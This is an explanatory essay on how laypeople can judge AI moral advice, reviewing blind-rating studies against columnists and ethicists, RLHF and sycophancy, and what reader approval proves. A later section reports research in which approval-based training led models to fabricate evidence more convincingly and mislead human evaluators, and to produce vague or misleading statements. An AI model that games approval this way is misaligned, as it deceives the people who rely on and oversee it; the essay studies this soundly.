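# How laypeople can judge AI moral advice that sounds better than expert advice

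## What a reader of AI moral advice has to judge

Moral advice is a recommendation about what someone ought to do, usually with reasons attached. People have long gone to friends, priests and teachers for it, and many now also ask language models, AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 68,000 messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They found that people increasingly used models as authorities on subjective personal questions, including moral ones, between 2023 and 2026. People were often unaware that they were doing this. Readers who do not know who wrote the advice often rate a model's moral advice as highly as a professional ethicist's, or higher. It is less clear what such a rating shows about whether the advice is right,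 or how a layperson, someone without special training in ethics, can find out more.

Suppose you promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and a stranger on the internet now offers $300. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used this dilemma in an experiment on why people follow such advice. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote four sentences for each side.

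According to the passage favoring the stranger, the $300 is a fair market opportunity that nobody could see when you made the deal, the extra $100 could go towards new equipment or a course, and your uncle will probably see the sale as a smart financial move. According to the passage favoring the uncle, keeping your word builds trust and shows that people can rely on you, and his gratitude will make you happier than the money could.

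Both passages are grammatical and written in a calm, confident tone. They come from the same model, so its general quality is no reason to trust one over the other. The researchers asked for both sides, but someone with a laptop to sell would normally see only one answer, and either one would have read well.

### Four questions that run together

A reader who finishes one of these passages and thinks "good advice" could mean that the text is well written or that the adviser usually gives sound recommendations. The reader could also mean that the reasons are true, relevant and strong enough to support the conclusion, or that the recommendation is right.

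The answers can differ. The passage for the stranger reads smoothly but leaves out the promise you made. A friend's text message, "u told him 200 so its 200", is worse prose, but it includes the promise, which is what makes the case a dilemma.

Reliability describes how an adviser does over many cases, so a reliable adviser can still be wrong about your laptop, and a careless one can be right by luck. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues call the danger of confusing the two the facsimile problem, because a language model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. One acceptable answer about a laptop is therefore weak evidence of how the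 model will handle the next dilemma.

A reader also has to judge the recommendation separately from the reasons given for it. Perhaps you should sell to your uncle, but the claim that his gratitude will make you happier than $100 would is still a guess about two people described to the model in only a sentence or two. Good reasons can also lead to the wrong conclusion if they leave out something important. Neither passage accounts for the possibility that you need the extra money to pay this month's rent.

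Perceived quality is how good readers say a piece of advice is. Correctness is whether the advice is morally right, or at least defensible, by some standard other than readers' approval. You want correct advice, but a survey of readers measures perceived quality.

### The novice and the expert

The difficulty is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Philosophers now call this the novice/expert problem. Grundmann, in *Experts*, asks how laypeople can distinguish genuine experts from false or overconfident ones when all of them will claim to be genuine. Laypeople face a related problem when two advisers disagree and they have to work out which is better.

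You can judge AI moral advice in broadly two ways. You can look at the evidence and arguments for a claim, or you can judge whoever makes it. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), an earlier paper with the same main title, gives an example of judging the source. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You no longer have that reason to believe his descriptions, even though they haven't changed.

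Readers can use an argument to judge either a claim or the person making it, and they go wrong by confusing the two. Goldman separates being convinced by an argument, because you can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion, from inferring that a speaker knows the subject because they argue well. The inference is sometimes fair. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some sign of who knows more, even to a listener who can't assess the objections. Goldman also mentions speed and smoothness as signs, but much weaker ones, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Grundmann doubts that skill in debate should carry much weight for a layperson, because a quack may perform as well as a real expert.

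The sceptical view looks stronger for language models. Quick, smooth answers are evidence that a person knows a subject only if people who know it give them more often than people who don't. GPT-4o wrote equally smoothly on both sides of the laptop question.

Grundmann gives several reasons why laypeople should not simply follow whichever adviser they find more convincing. On specialised topics they often don't know what to think. When they do, their sense of what is convincing is not a reliable guide to the truth, and many correct scientific theories strike them as absurd. Someone who consults an expert is also supposed to rely on the expert's reasoning instead of their own. Goldman is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use, including the arguments themselves and the advisers' past records.

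### How a language model arrives at its advice

In the first stage of training, an automatic procedure adjusts a language model until it predicts well which word, or part of a word, comes next in an enormous body of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. After only this first stage, it can argue either side of a moral question, because people have written arguments for both.

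Developers then train the model further so that it behaves like a helpful assistant, and human ratings are one of their main tools. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same question, often two at a time, and say which they prefer. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r. The gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other. In the most widely used version:

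probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%. The developers then train the language model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

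In an invented example, a model asked about the laptop at first gives a warm, reassuring answer 30% of the time and a blunt one 70% of the time. Raters prefer the warm answer in 73% of comparisons. Training with β at 1 raises the share of warm answers to 54%. Training with β at 2 raises it to 76%, which is slightly higher than the raters' 73%.

The formula has no term for whether the advice is right. Correctness affects the training only to the extent that raters recognise and prefer it. Presumably they often do, and training on their choices then makes the advice better as well as more likeable. But Shapira and colleagues contrast this kind of training with tasks where a proof checker or a software test can score the answer directly. No such check exists for advice about a promise to an uncle. Readers who rate the finished advice in a blind comparison are measuring something close to what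 the training has already increased.

Readers respond partly to fluency, the ease with which they can read and understand a text, and partly to confidence cues, the words, numbers or tone that signal how sure the adviser is. GPT-4o's passage for the uncle contains no "perhaps", and in it his gratitude "will" bring you fulfilment. Models can also sound confident when much more is at stake. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a study, led by researchers at Penn State University, that compared leading models' judgements with people's on which of several patients should receive the only available kidney. The models showed little of the indecision that people express over such choices, and sounded confident where there was no clear right answer.

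Whether confidence deserves any attention depends on calibration, the match between an adviser's stated confidence and the share of its claims that prove right. When a well-calibrated adviser is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. (Goldman uses the same word, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, for something else: a scientist's practice of judging colleagues by comparing their views with his or her own.)

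Deference means adopting a judgement because the adviser made it, not because you see the reasons for it. If you sell to your uncle because that was the model's advice, you have deferred. If you read the model's answer, remember that he is counting on your word, and see for yourself that this matters more than $100, you have weighed a reason. Landes and colleagues note that people can do both at once, and this is probably common.

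### Why morality is harder than the weather

Laypeople can check weather forecasts in a way that they mostly can't check moral advice. They may not understand the physics behind a forecast, but they can look out of the window two days later to see whether it was right. Grundmann uses forecasts to show how a claim that only experts could assess may become one that anybody can assess. Medical treatments are harder to judge, since some patients recover without treatment and others die despite it, but a trial with enough patients can still show which of two treatments works better.

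In the laptop case, events can test one part of GPT-4o's advice, the prediction that your uncle would understand, but not the moral question of how much a promise should weigh against $100. Even if you sell to the stranger and your uncle laughs it off and finds a better machine for $180, anyone who thinks that promises bind will say you were wrong to break your word and got away with it. If you sell to your uncle instead and the laptop dies within a month, he will be annoyed, but few people would conclude that you ought to have broken the promise.

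Readers also have no agreed set of correct answers to check the advice against. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar start from what the political philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that reasonable people can disagree. They argue that most moral problems above a certain level of complexity therefore have no single correct verdict against which to mark a model. Of the 69 papers they surveyed that test the ethical competence of language models, 52 still compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of online workers or experts. Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because different ways of combining people's judgements give different results and there is no neutral way to choose among them.

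Some answers are still better than others. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, and they prefer to ask whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could accept. Only 10 of the 69 papers checked that. For the laptop, the range plausibly includes selling to your uncle for $200. It also includes phoning him to explain the other offer and ask whether he minds. It does not include telling him that the laptop has broken and quietly taking the $300. A layperson can therefore often hope to establish that advice is defensible, but only sometimes that it is the one right answer.

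Philosophers disagree about whether moral experts exist. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* lists several grounds for doubt: there may be nothing to know in morality, nobody may be better placed than anyone else to know it, or there may be experts whom ordinary people can't identify. The second seems too strong for a subject such as organ allocation, where some people have spent years on the arguments and others have never heard them, but it is much more plausible for a personal matter such as a promise to an uncle.

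Laypeople have one advantage with moral advice that they lack with medicine or the weather, which is their own experience of the subject. Goldman's novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them. Hardly any adult is in that position about promises, having made, kept and broken them, and received them from others. Deferring to experts is normal in many fields but looks suspicious in morality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this by arguing that moral deference resembles deferring to an epistemic peer, someone about as well placed to judge as you are. If that is right, Grundmann's warning against relying on your own reasons applies much less to everyday moral questions, because your own reasons are worth something there.

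How useful they are depends on the question. You can see without help that the passage for the stranger leaves out the promise. But if you asked whether to approve a risky operation for a parent who can no longer decide, you might not know what the answer left out.

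## How readers rate AI moral advice against advice from people

Since 2023, researchers have run a series of experiments in which people read one moral text by a language model and another by a human author, then either score each text or pick the better one. In most of these experiments, readers don't know who or what wrote each text. They have usually rated the AI's text as highly as the human's or higher, but the size of the difference varies a lot, and so does the quality of the human texts.

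### Advice columnists and students

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took 50 readers' questions from ten well-known advice columns, including Dear Prudence, Miss Manners and The Ethicist in the New York Times. They gave each question to OpenAI's GPT-4 and kept its first answer. Each of 404 participants read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, and chose which was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better overall. Participants clearly preferred GPT-4's answers on all five measures.

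GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words, against 142 for the columnists'. Longer answers can include more, so the researchers ran a second survey, with 401 participants, in which they told GPT-4 to stay within the columnist's word count. The averages were then 143 and 142 words, and participants still rated GPT-4 higher on every measure. The published test statistics imply that about 73% of participants in the second survey thought GPT-4's answer was better, 77% thought it more complete and 69% more empathetic.

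This is the widest margin over professional writers in any of the studies described here. Part of the reason may be that newspaper columnists have to entertain other readers as well as help the person who wrote in, and several of the ten columns deal mainly with etiquette or office life, where a brisk answer is normal. Most participants still preferred a human to a computer for answering a question of their own (77% in the first survey and 85% in the second). They did not know which of the two answers the computer had written, and their guesses were no better than chance.

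In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared explanations of why an act is or isn't wrong, rather than advice. They borrowed the idea of a comparative Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if judges find its moral responses at least as good as a person's. They collected answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. For each of ten acts, they paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first response to a prompt that asked it to be brief.

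In one case, a man who wants drug money follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the passer-by's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and was perpetuating a cycle of addiction and harm. Both texts call the robbery wrong, so readers who preferred GPT-4's text preferred its explanation.

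Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks and were included in the analysis. They compared ten pairs of texts on ten qualities. For each quality, a person's score could range from +10, for choosing the student every time, to −10, for choosing GPT-4 every time. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and agreement, and −1 for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and which author seemed the better person. Compassion, emotion and bias showed no significant difference. Before being told, only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the texts.

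The paper describes the overall effect as large (r = −0.64). This r is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants, and it mostly reflects how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4 rather than how far they leaned. The median overall score was −1.4 on a scale that goes down to −10, so a typical reader favoured GPT-4 in only one or two more pairs than they favoured the student. The lean was stronger for moral wrongs such as the robbery than for breaches of convention such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to wording.

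### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

Even the best of 68 undergraduates is a fairly undemanding standard. Two later studies used the work of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University who writes The Ethicist.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first compared an AI model with ordinary people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults read moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and by other participants. They rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its judgements slightly more often.

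In the second study, 900 participants rated advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Appiah on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct". Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

GPT-4o's average lead over Appiah was slight. With 900 raters, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and many readers may still have preferred Appiah. The Decoder's headline goes further than this evidence, since the study involved one expert and measured what readers thought of his columns. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead.

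GPT-4o may have had another advantage. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out that some of the columns in that comparison date from the period covered by its training data. Their own study used 20 dilemmas that the New York Times published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in writing style would not decide the result. Terwiesch later told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that the model "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Readers therefore compared Appiah's replies with GPT-4's imitation of him rather than with its usual answers.

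The raters in the pilot study, in the autumn of 2023, were 100 people from the online research platform Prolific, 69 business students at the Wharton School, and 17 ethics experts, most of them academics and the rest clergy. Some raters scored one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, from 1 to 7. The AI's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from −0.26 to 0.48. This shows no clear difference between the two and rules out all but a small advantage for Appiah.

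Other raters saw both answers side by side and picked the more useful one, a method that can reveal preferences too slight to affect scores. Overall, they chose the AI's answer 57% of the time. Laypeople chose it 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3% and experts 55.5%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant.

The expert result matters most but is also the weakest, because only 11 of the 17 experts were in the group that chose between answers. Their preference for GPT-4 was 55.5%, with a confidence interval, converted to percentages, of about 34% to 75%. The data would fit a profession that prefers Appiah two times out of three, or one that prefers GPT-4 three times out of four. The 55.5% therefore does not prove that ethicists favour AI advice, but it does count against the idea that people with training see at once that the advice is bad.

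### Before and after reading the advice

In the main study, Meincke and colleagues asked whether people would want the AI's advice and whether reading it would change their minds. They divided 642 online participants into three groups and showed each person five of the same 20 dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
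| Both answers, with their sources shown | Which advice was more useful to the person asking | 46.8% |
| Both answers, with their sources hidden | Which advice was more useful to the person asking | 53.7% |

The 27.4% and 46.8% figures come from different questions. People who had seen only the dilemma said whom they wanted to hear from, while everyone else said which text was more useful. The paper's abstract presents the rise as distrust giving way once people see how good the advice is, but somebody could easily want a person's advice about an affair and still find a chatbot's three paragraphs more useful than a columnist's. Participants in Howe and colleagues' surveys said something very similar. Meincke and colleagues had registered a slightly different question in advance, and they acknowledge that the new wording may explain part of the rise, though nobody can tell from these data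 how much.

The rise from 46.8% to 53.7% is easier to interpret, because the two groups answered the same question about the same texts and only the labels differed. Hiding the source led readers to choose the AI about 7 more times in every 100.

The 53.7% is lower than the pilot's 59.6%, but it is the best available estimate of how GPT-4 does against Appiah when laypeople choose blind, since it comes from 212 people and over 1,000 choices. When the same participants scored the advice from 1 to 7, the AI's lead was again 0.11 points, which could be due to chance. A programming error removed the attention checks that should have followed each dilemma. Inattentive answers would tend to push the result towards an even split, so the real preference could be somewhat stronger. Even so, this looks much more like a near tie than like the lopsided result against the ten advice columns.

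The results also varied by dilemma. In 4 of the 20, a smaller share of people chose the AI after reading the advice than before. One was about moving somebody's unattended beach gear, and another about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. In these cases, Appiah told the person clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. These dilemmas were also less emotional than those about, for example, infidelity.

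Either difference might explain the reversal. The researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and four cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart. It is plausible that readers like a thoughtful survey of the considerations when a marriage is at stake, but just want an answer when the problem is minor, like the one about the beach towel.

### Who did the rating

Most of the raters were paid members of online panels. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted by Scientific American, objected that a person reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about at length. He called it "wrongheaded" to treat the average judgement of such raters as more reliable than Appiah's. His objection has some merit. Meincke and colleagues discarded responses that took less than 20 seconds, but that is very little time to read a dilemma and two answers.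 Their expert panel was a reasonable response to the objection but was too small to settle it.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about self-discipline rather than moral advice. The raters were 161 teachers, human resources staff, counsellors, coaches and others who give advice for a living. The paper calls them experts, but acknowledges that they may not technically be. They read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each of 50 posts, the researchers collected four replies: the comment with the most votes, another highly ranked comment, and one answer each from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. The raters saw all four without labels.

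Both models ranked clearly above both human comments. The gap widened when raters had to consider which advice would help the person most over several months. Raters preferred the AI's answers even though they were fairly good at identifying them when asked to at the end. Because the posts dated from April 2024 or earlier, the models might have seen some of them in training. Three of the researchers therefore rated GPT-4o's advice against the top comment on 20 posts from November 2025, and GPT-4o again ranked higher.

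Another 49 raters then compared edited versions of the replies to 25 of the posts. The top Reddit comment came first for overall quality after a language model had found and filled its gaps, ahead of GPT-4o's own answer after similar editing. This editing lengthened the comments from an average of 113 words to 317. Another version, which a model had revised to follow earlier raters' suggestions, stayed at about 120 words and came last. Length may explain much of this result, although Howe and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept most of its lead over columnists at equal length. For long-term benefit, the edited GPT-4o answers came first.

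This study shows that casual readers aren't the only people who prefer AI advice. The study has less to do with ethics, since most questions about self-discipline aren't moral questions and popular Reddit commenters aren't ethicists. The raters' jobs also involve practical guidance more than moral argument, so their ratings can't substitute for those of a large panel of ethicists, which nobody has yet assembled.

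The preference for human justifications doesn't appear in every study. In the experiments reported in *A moral Turing test*, a paper on Google DeepMind's research site, people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices by humans and by language models. They showed no overall preference for the human justifications, and they favoured the models' in particularly difficult moral scenarios.

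### What the studies measured

All of these studies measured approval of a text. Meincke and colleagues define the quality of advice as how useful people say it is, or how often they choose it. Dillion and colleagues asked how correct the advice was, but the answers were still readers' opinions. None of these studies checked the advice against a standard independent of the raters, or followed up people who had acted on it. Approval doesn't necessarily change what people do, either. Cheung (2026) reports in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that participants in a live-chat experiment found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made much the same donations.

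The readers were also judging advice on other people's problems, which they read as tidy written accounts. Such accounts can make a model look more capable than it is, because somebody has already decided which facts to include. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Discerning What Matters*. They first gave 12 short moral cases from earlier research to six models and to 22 people without training in philosophy, and kept the most thorough human answer to each case. Then 590 raters, who weren't told the sources, compared the answers in pairs on five skills, such as picking out the morally relevant facts and weighing them.

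No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five criteria. GPT-4o did best at picking out the relevant facts, scoring 0.33 above the human answers. Under the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into predicted choices, GPT-4o's answer has about a 58% chance of being rated above a human answer on this criterion. The chance was lower, about 54%, for explaining why those facts mattered, and the other five models had no significant advantage over the human answers there.

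The researchers then wrote new cases in which they buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. On these cases, several models did significantly worse than humans at identifying what mattered. This seriously limits the columnist studies, because an editor has presumably trimmed a letter to The Ethicist before a model sees it, whereas someone describing a family quarrel will include many irrelevant details and may leave out a relevant one.

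The comparisons with columnists, students and Appiah are also limited by their use of older models. They tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which readers compare a professional ethicist's advice with advice from a model released that year without knowing which is which.

The closest evidence compares models' answers with ethicists' checklists. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover, weighted by importance. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, open-ended answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned 68% and 71% of the available credit. When the models wrote checklists themselves, their lists covered 88% and 89% of what the philosophers had included and added many considerations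 the philosophers had left out.

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than earlier tests suggested. They may be right, at least about models' ability to recognise what is relevant, but another language model did the scoring, and no reader chose between a philosopher's advice and a model's. Kumar and colleagues' raters scored GPT-5 slightly below GPT-4o on almost every quality, so although a 2026 model might well beat Appiah by more than GPT-4o did, that isn't a safe assumption.

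## Whether a higher rating means better advice

It is natural to hear that most readers preferred GPT-4's answer and conclude that GPT-4 gave better advice. Anyone who does this is relying on an argument:

1. Readers prefer the AI's advice to the human's.
2. Readers' preferences track moral quality.
3. So the AI's advice is morally better.

The experiments support the claim about what readers prefer, although the margin over Appiah was small. None of them tested whether the advice readers preferred was morally better.

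Readers' preferences track the quality of advice if readers are more likely to prefer the AI's advice when it is better than when it is worse, even if they sometimes pick the worse advice. How much more likely they are determines how strongly a preference counts as evidence that the advice is better.

### What a preference is worth

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and you multiply your earlier odds by it:

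new odds = old odds × (chance readers prefer the AI's advice if it is better ÷ chance they prefer it if it is worse)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader prefers the AI's advice 65% of the time when it is better, and still prefers it 55% of the time when it is worse, because it is so well written. The likelihood ratio is 65/55, or 1.18. If the reader started with even odds that the AI's advice was better, preferring it raises those odds to 1.18 to 1, a probability of 54%.

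Now suppose an editor rewrites both answers in the same style, and the reader prefers the AI's advice 60% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. That preference is 1.5 times as likely when the AI's advice is better, so it raises a 50% chance that the advice is better to 60%. The reader prefers the AI's advice less often than before, but the preference is now stronger evidence that the advice is better.

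A loss for the AI can also be informative. In the original style, the reader prefers the human's advice 35% of the time when the AI's advice is better and 45% of the time when it is worse. If the reader prefers the human's advice, the probability that it is better therefore rises from 50% to 56%. This is a slightly larger increase than for the AI's advice when the reader prefers that.

A large survey would not necessarily solve the problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses the Condorcet jury theorem, which AI researchers have used to explain why a crowd can outperform its members. The theorem assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that they vote independently. Under those conditions, the majority is right more often than a single voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

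But in the invented example, when the AI's advice is worse, only 45% of readers choose the better answer, so adding readers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 101 independent readers, a majority would prefer the AI's advice 99.9% of the time if it were better and about 84% of the time if it were worse. The ratio is again 1.18, so a majority preference among 101 people is no stronger evidence than one person's preference. With 1,001 readers, the AI would win more than 99.9% of the time either way, so winning would be almost no evidence that its advice is better.

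Laypeople chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time. GPT-4's advice could have been slightly better, or slightly worse but more appealing. Surveying more people reduces the error due to chance, but it can't separate those two explanations. The exact percentage would help if we knew, for example, that AI advice wins 65% of the time when it is better and 55% when it is worse, but nobody knows the equivalent figures for real moral advice.

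### What happens when approval is the goal

Developers train models partly on what raters like, which can make approval weaker evidence that an answer is sound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before training, readers approve of 60% of a model's sound answers and 40% of its unsound ones. After training, they approve of 90% and 85%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.06. This is a selection effect, because training favours answers that please raters, whether or not they are sound. It is also an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

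The advice may still have improved. If training also raised the share of sound answers from 50% to 60%, an approved answer would have a 61% chance of being sound, compared with 60% before training. A reader would be right to trust it about as much as before, but nearly all of that trust would now rest on the model's general record, because the reader's approval would add only about one percentage point.

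How bad the effect is depends on the raters. Shapira and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates with higher rewards among the answers the model would already give. (Strictly, the trait must correlate with an exponential function of the reward, so a few very high-scoring answers can matter a lot.) If raters consistently marked down advice that ignored a promise, training would make that omission rarer. The researchers were mainly concerned with agreement with users' false beliefs. In their computational experiments, the reward often favoured one kind of answer over the other, and this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

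The same thing can happen without further training if a developer has the model write several answers and shows the user only the one that the reward model scores highest. The more answers the model writes, the more strongly this selects for whatever raises the reward model's score.

Human columnists face some of this pressure too, since newspapers presumably prefer to keep the ones readers enjoy. But columnists don't adjust their writing to thousands of comparisons between alternative drafts, so the pressure on them is probably much weaker.

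### An experiment with known answers

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether training on approval raises approval without raising correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reading comprehension and programming. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from other readers who had no time limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

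Training the models on human preferences, or an imitation of them, raised evaluators' approval of the models' work by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but barely improved correctness. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version and from 47% to 70% in the other. The trained model still made up evidence, but more convincingly, and it contradicted itself less. *The Policy Cliff*, a theoretical paper from the following year, called the result a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of what a badly specified reward can do.

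The result now looks much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll on the blog of the ICLR machine learning conference, reports problems they found in the code. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

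Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the reading task with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the programming task or the study with human evaluators.

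The original researchers replied to *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* in the LessWrong version of the post. They argued that cutting long inputs is common in such training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human raters without time to check it. Their critics replied that the original paper had not mentioned these features.

The critics are right that the reading experiment doesn't show what ordinary, competent training does. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some separate evidence. After training on human feedback, over 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims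 and literally true but misleading statements.

The faulty experiment may be more relevant to moral advice than the repaired one. The model learned to give correct answers once the reward model had the text it needed to recognise them. A rater who compares two answers about selling a laptop to an uncle has no text that contains the solution. But raters know a good deal about promises and family, so they are better placed than a reward model without the text. Training on their choices probably gives results somewhere between those of the two experiments.

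Evaluators in the reading task misjudged 41–43% of the answers even before the disputed training began, so this finding doesn't depend on it. By guessing, they would have misjudged 50%. They were experienced readers who had the passage in front of them and earned more when they were right. They had only three minutes, but many raters probably spend no longer than that on a moral dilemma.

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure approval and correctness separately, which they can't do for a contested moral question. The results show that approval and correctness can differ, but not how much they differ for moral advice. Schuster and Kilov make a similar point with face recognition. If a system correctly labels blurry photographs of Barack Obama, whose face it has learned well, you can't assume it will recognise the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd. Readers who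 reliably reject advice to rob someone might likewise misjudge advice on a hard question about a dying parent.

### What "correct" could mean

The discussion so far has assumed that one piece of advice is in fact better than the other. People who agree that readers can misjudge which is better may still disagree about what those readers would be getting wrong.

Moral realists think that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or says. (Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, adds that moral claims express beliefs and that we should take moral language literally.) On this view, every reader in a survey could be wrong. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth and so wrongly approves of endangering old people to protect the young. Surveying more members of that society would not correct the mistake.

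Some philosophers think instead that moral truth depends on the commitments of the people making moral judgements. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* calls this constructivism and notes that some versions, such as Christine Korsgaard's, make certain acts wrong for everybody. Other versions allow right and wrong to vary from person to person. If they do vary, the preferences of 900 strangers are poor evidence about what you should do, unless those strangers share your commitments. Your own approval would count for more, but you could still be wrong about what your commitments imply. A person who cares deeply about keeping promises might like the idea of spending the extra $100 on a course so much that they forget they made a promise.

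Readers' approval seems closer to the standard if morality depends on what reasonable people could accept, but a survey measures what people preferred after a quick read, whether or not their views are reasonable. Schuster and Kilov count a moral view as reasonable only if it is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance. The survey also leaves out the uncle, who has more at stake than any of the raters. A democratic decision could give people a reason to accept a result they think is wrong, but collecting ratings doesn't amount to one, because the raters don't deliberate together and those who help to train a model don't know what policy their choices will produce.

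If someone only wants defensible advice, both answers may qualify. When one adviser recommends selling to your uncle and the other recommends phoning him first, a reader's preference for one doesn't show whether it is defensible. The reader may just like its tone or find it more practical. Preferences become relevant when one answer is indefensible, such as telling your uncle that the laptop has broken. To test whether readers can recognize indefensible advice, researchers would have to deliberately include some that is as well written as the good advice.

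### Whether an ethicist is a good yardstick

Outscoring a professional ethicist is more impressive than outscoring a neighbour only if ethicists give better moral advice than neighbours do. For much of the twentieth century, leading philosophers denied that giving moral advice was their job. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong.

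*Moral Experts* (Singer, 1972) argues that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time to think will reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. For example, to decide whether to eat meat, you need facts about animal suffering, farming, health and food supplies. You also have to work out which facts are relevant, combine them with your moral views, and watch for the bias that comes from liking meat. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had objected that telling right from wrong is a matter of caring, not expertise. Singer replied that caring isn't enough when values conflict, for example when a rich man overpays you and you could either return the extra money or give it to famine relief.

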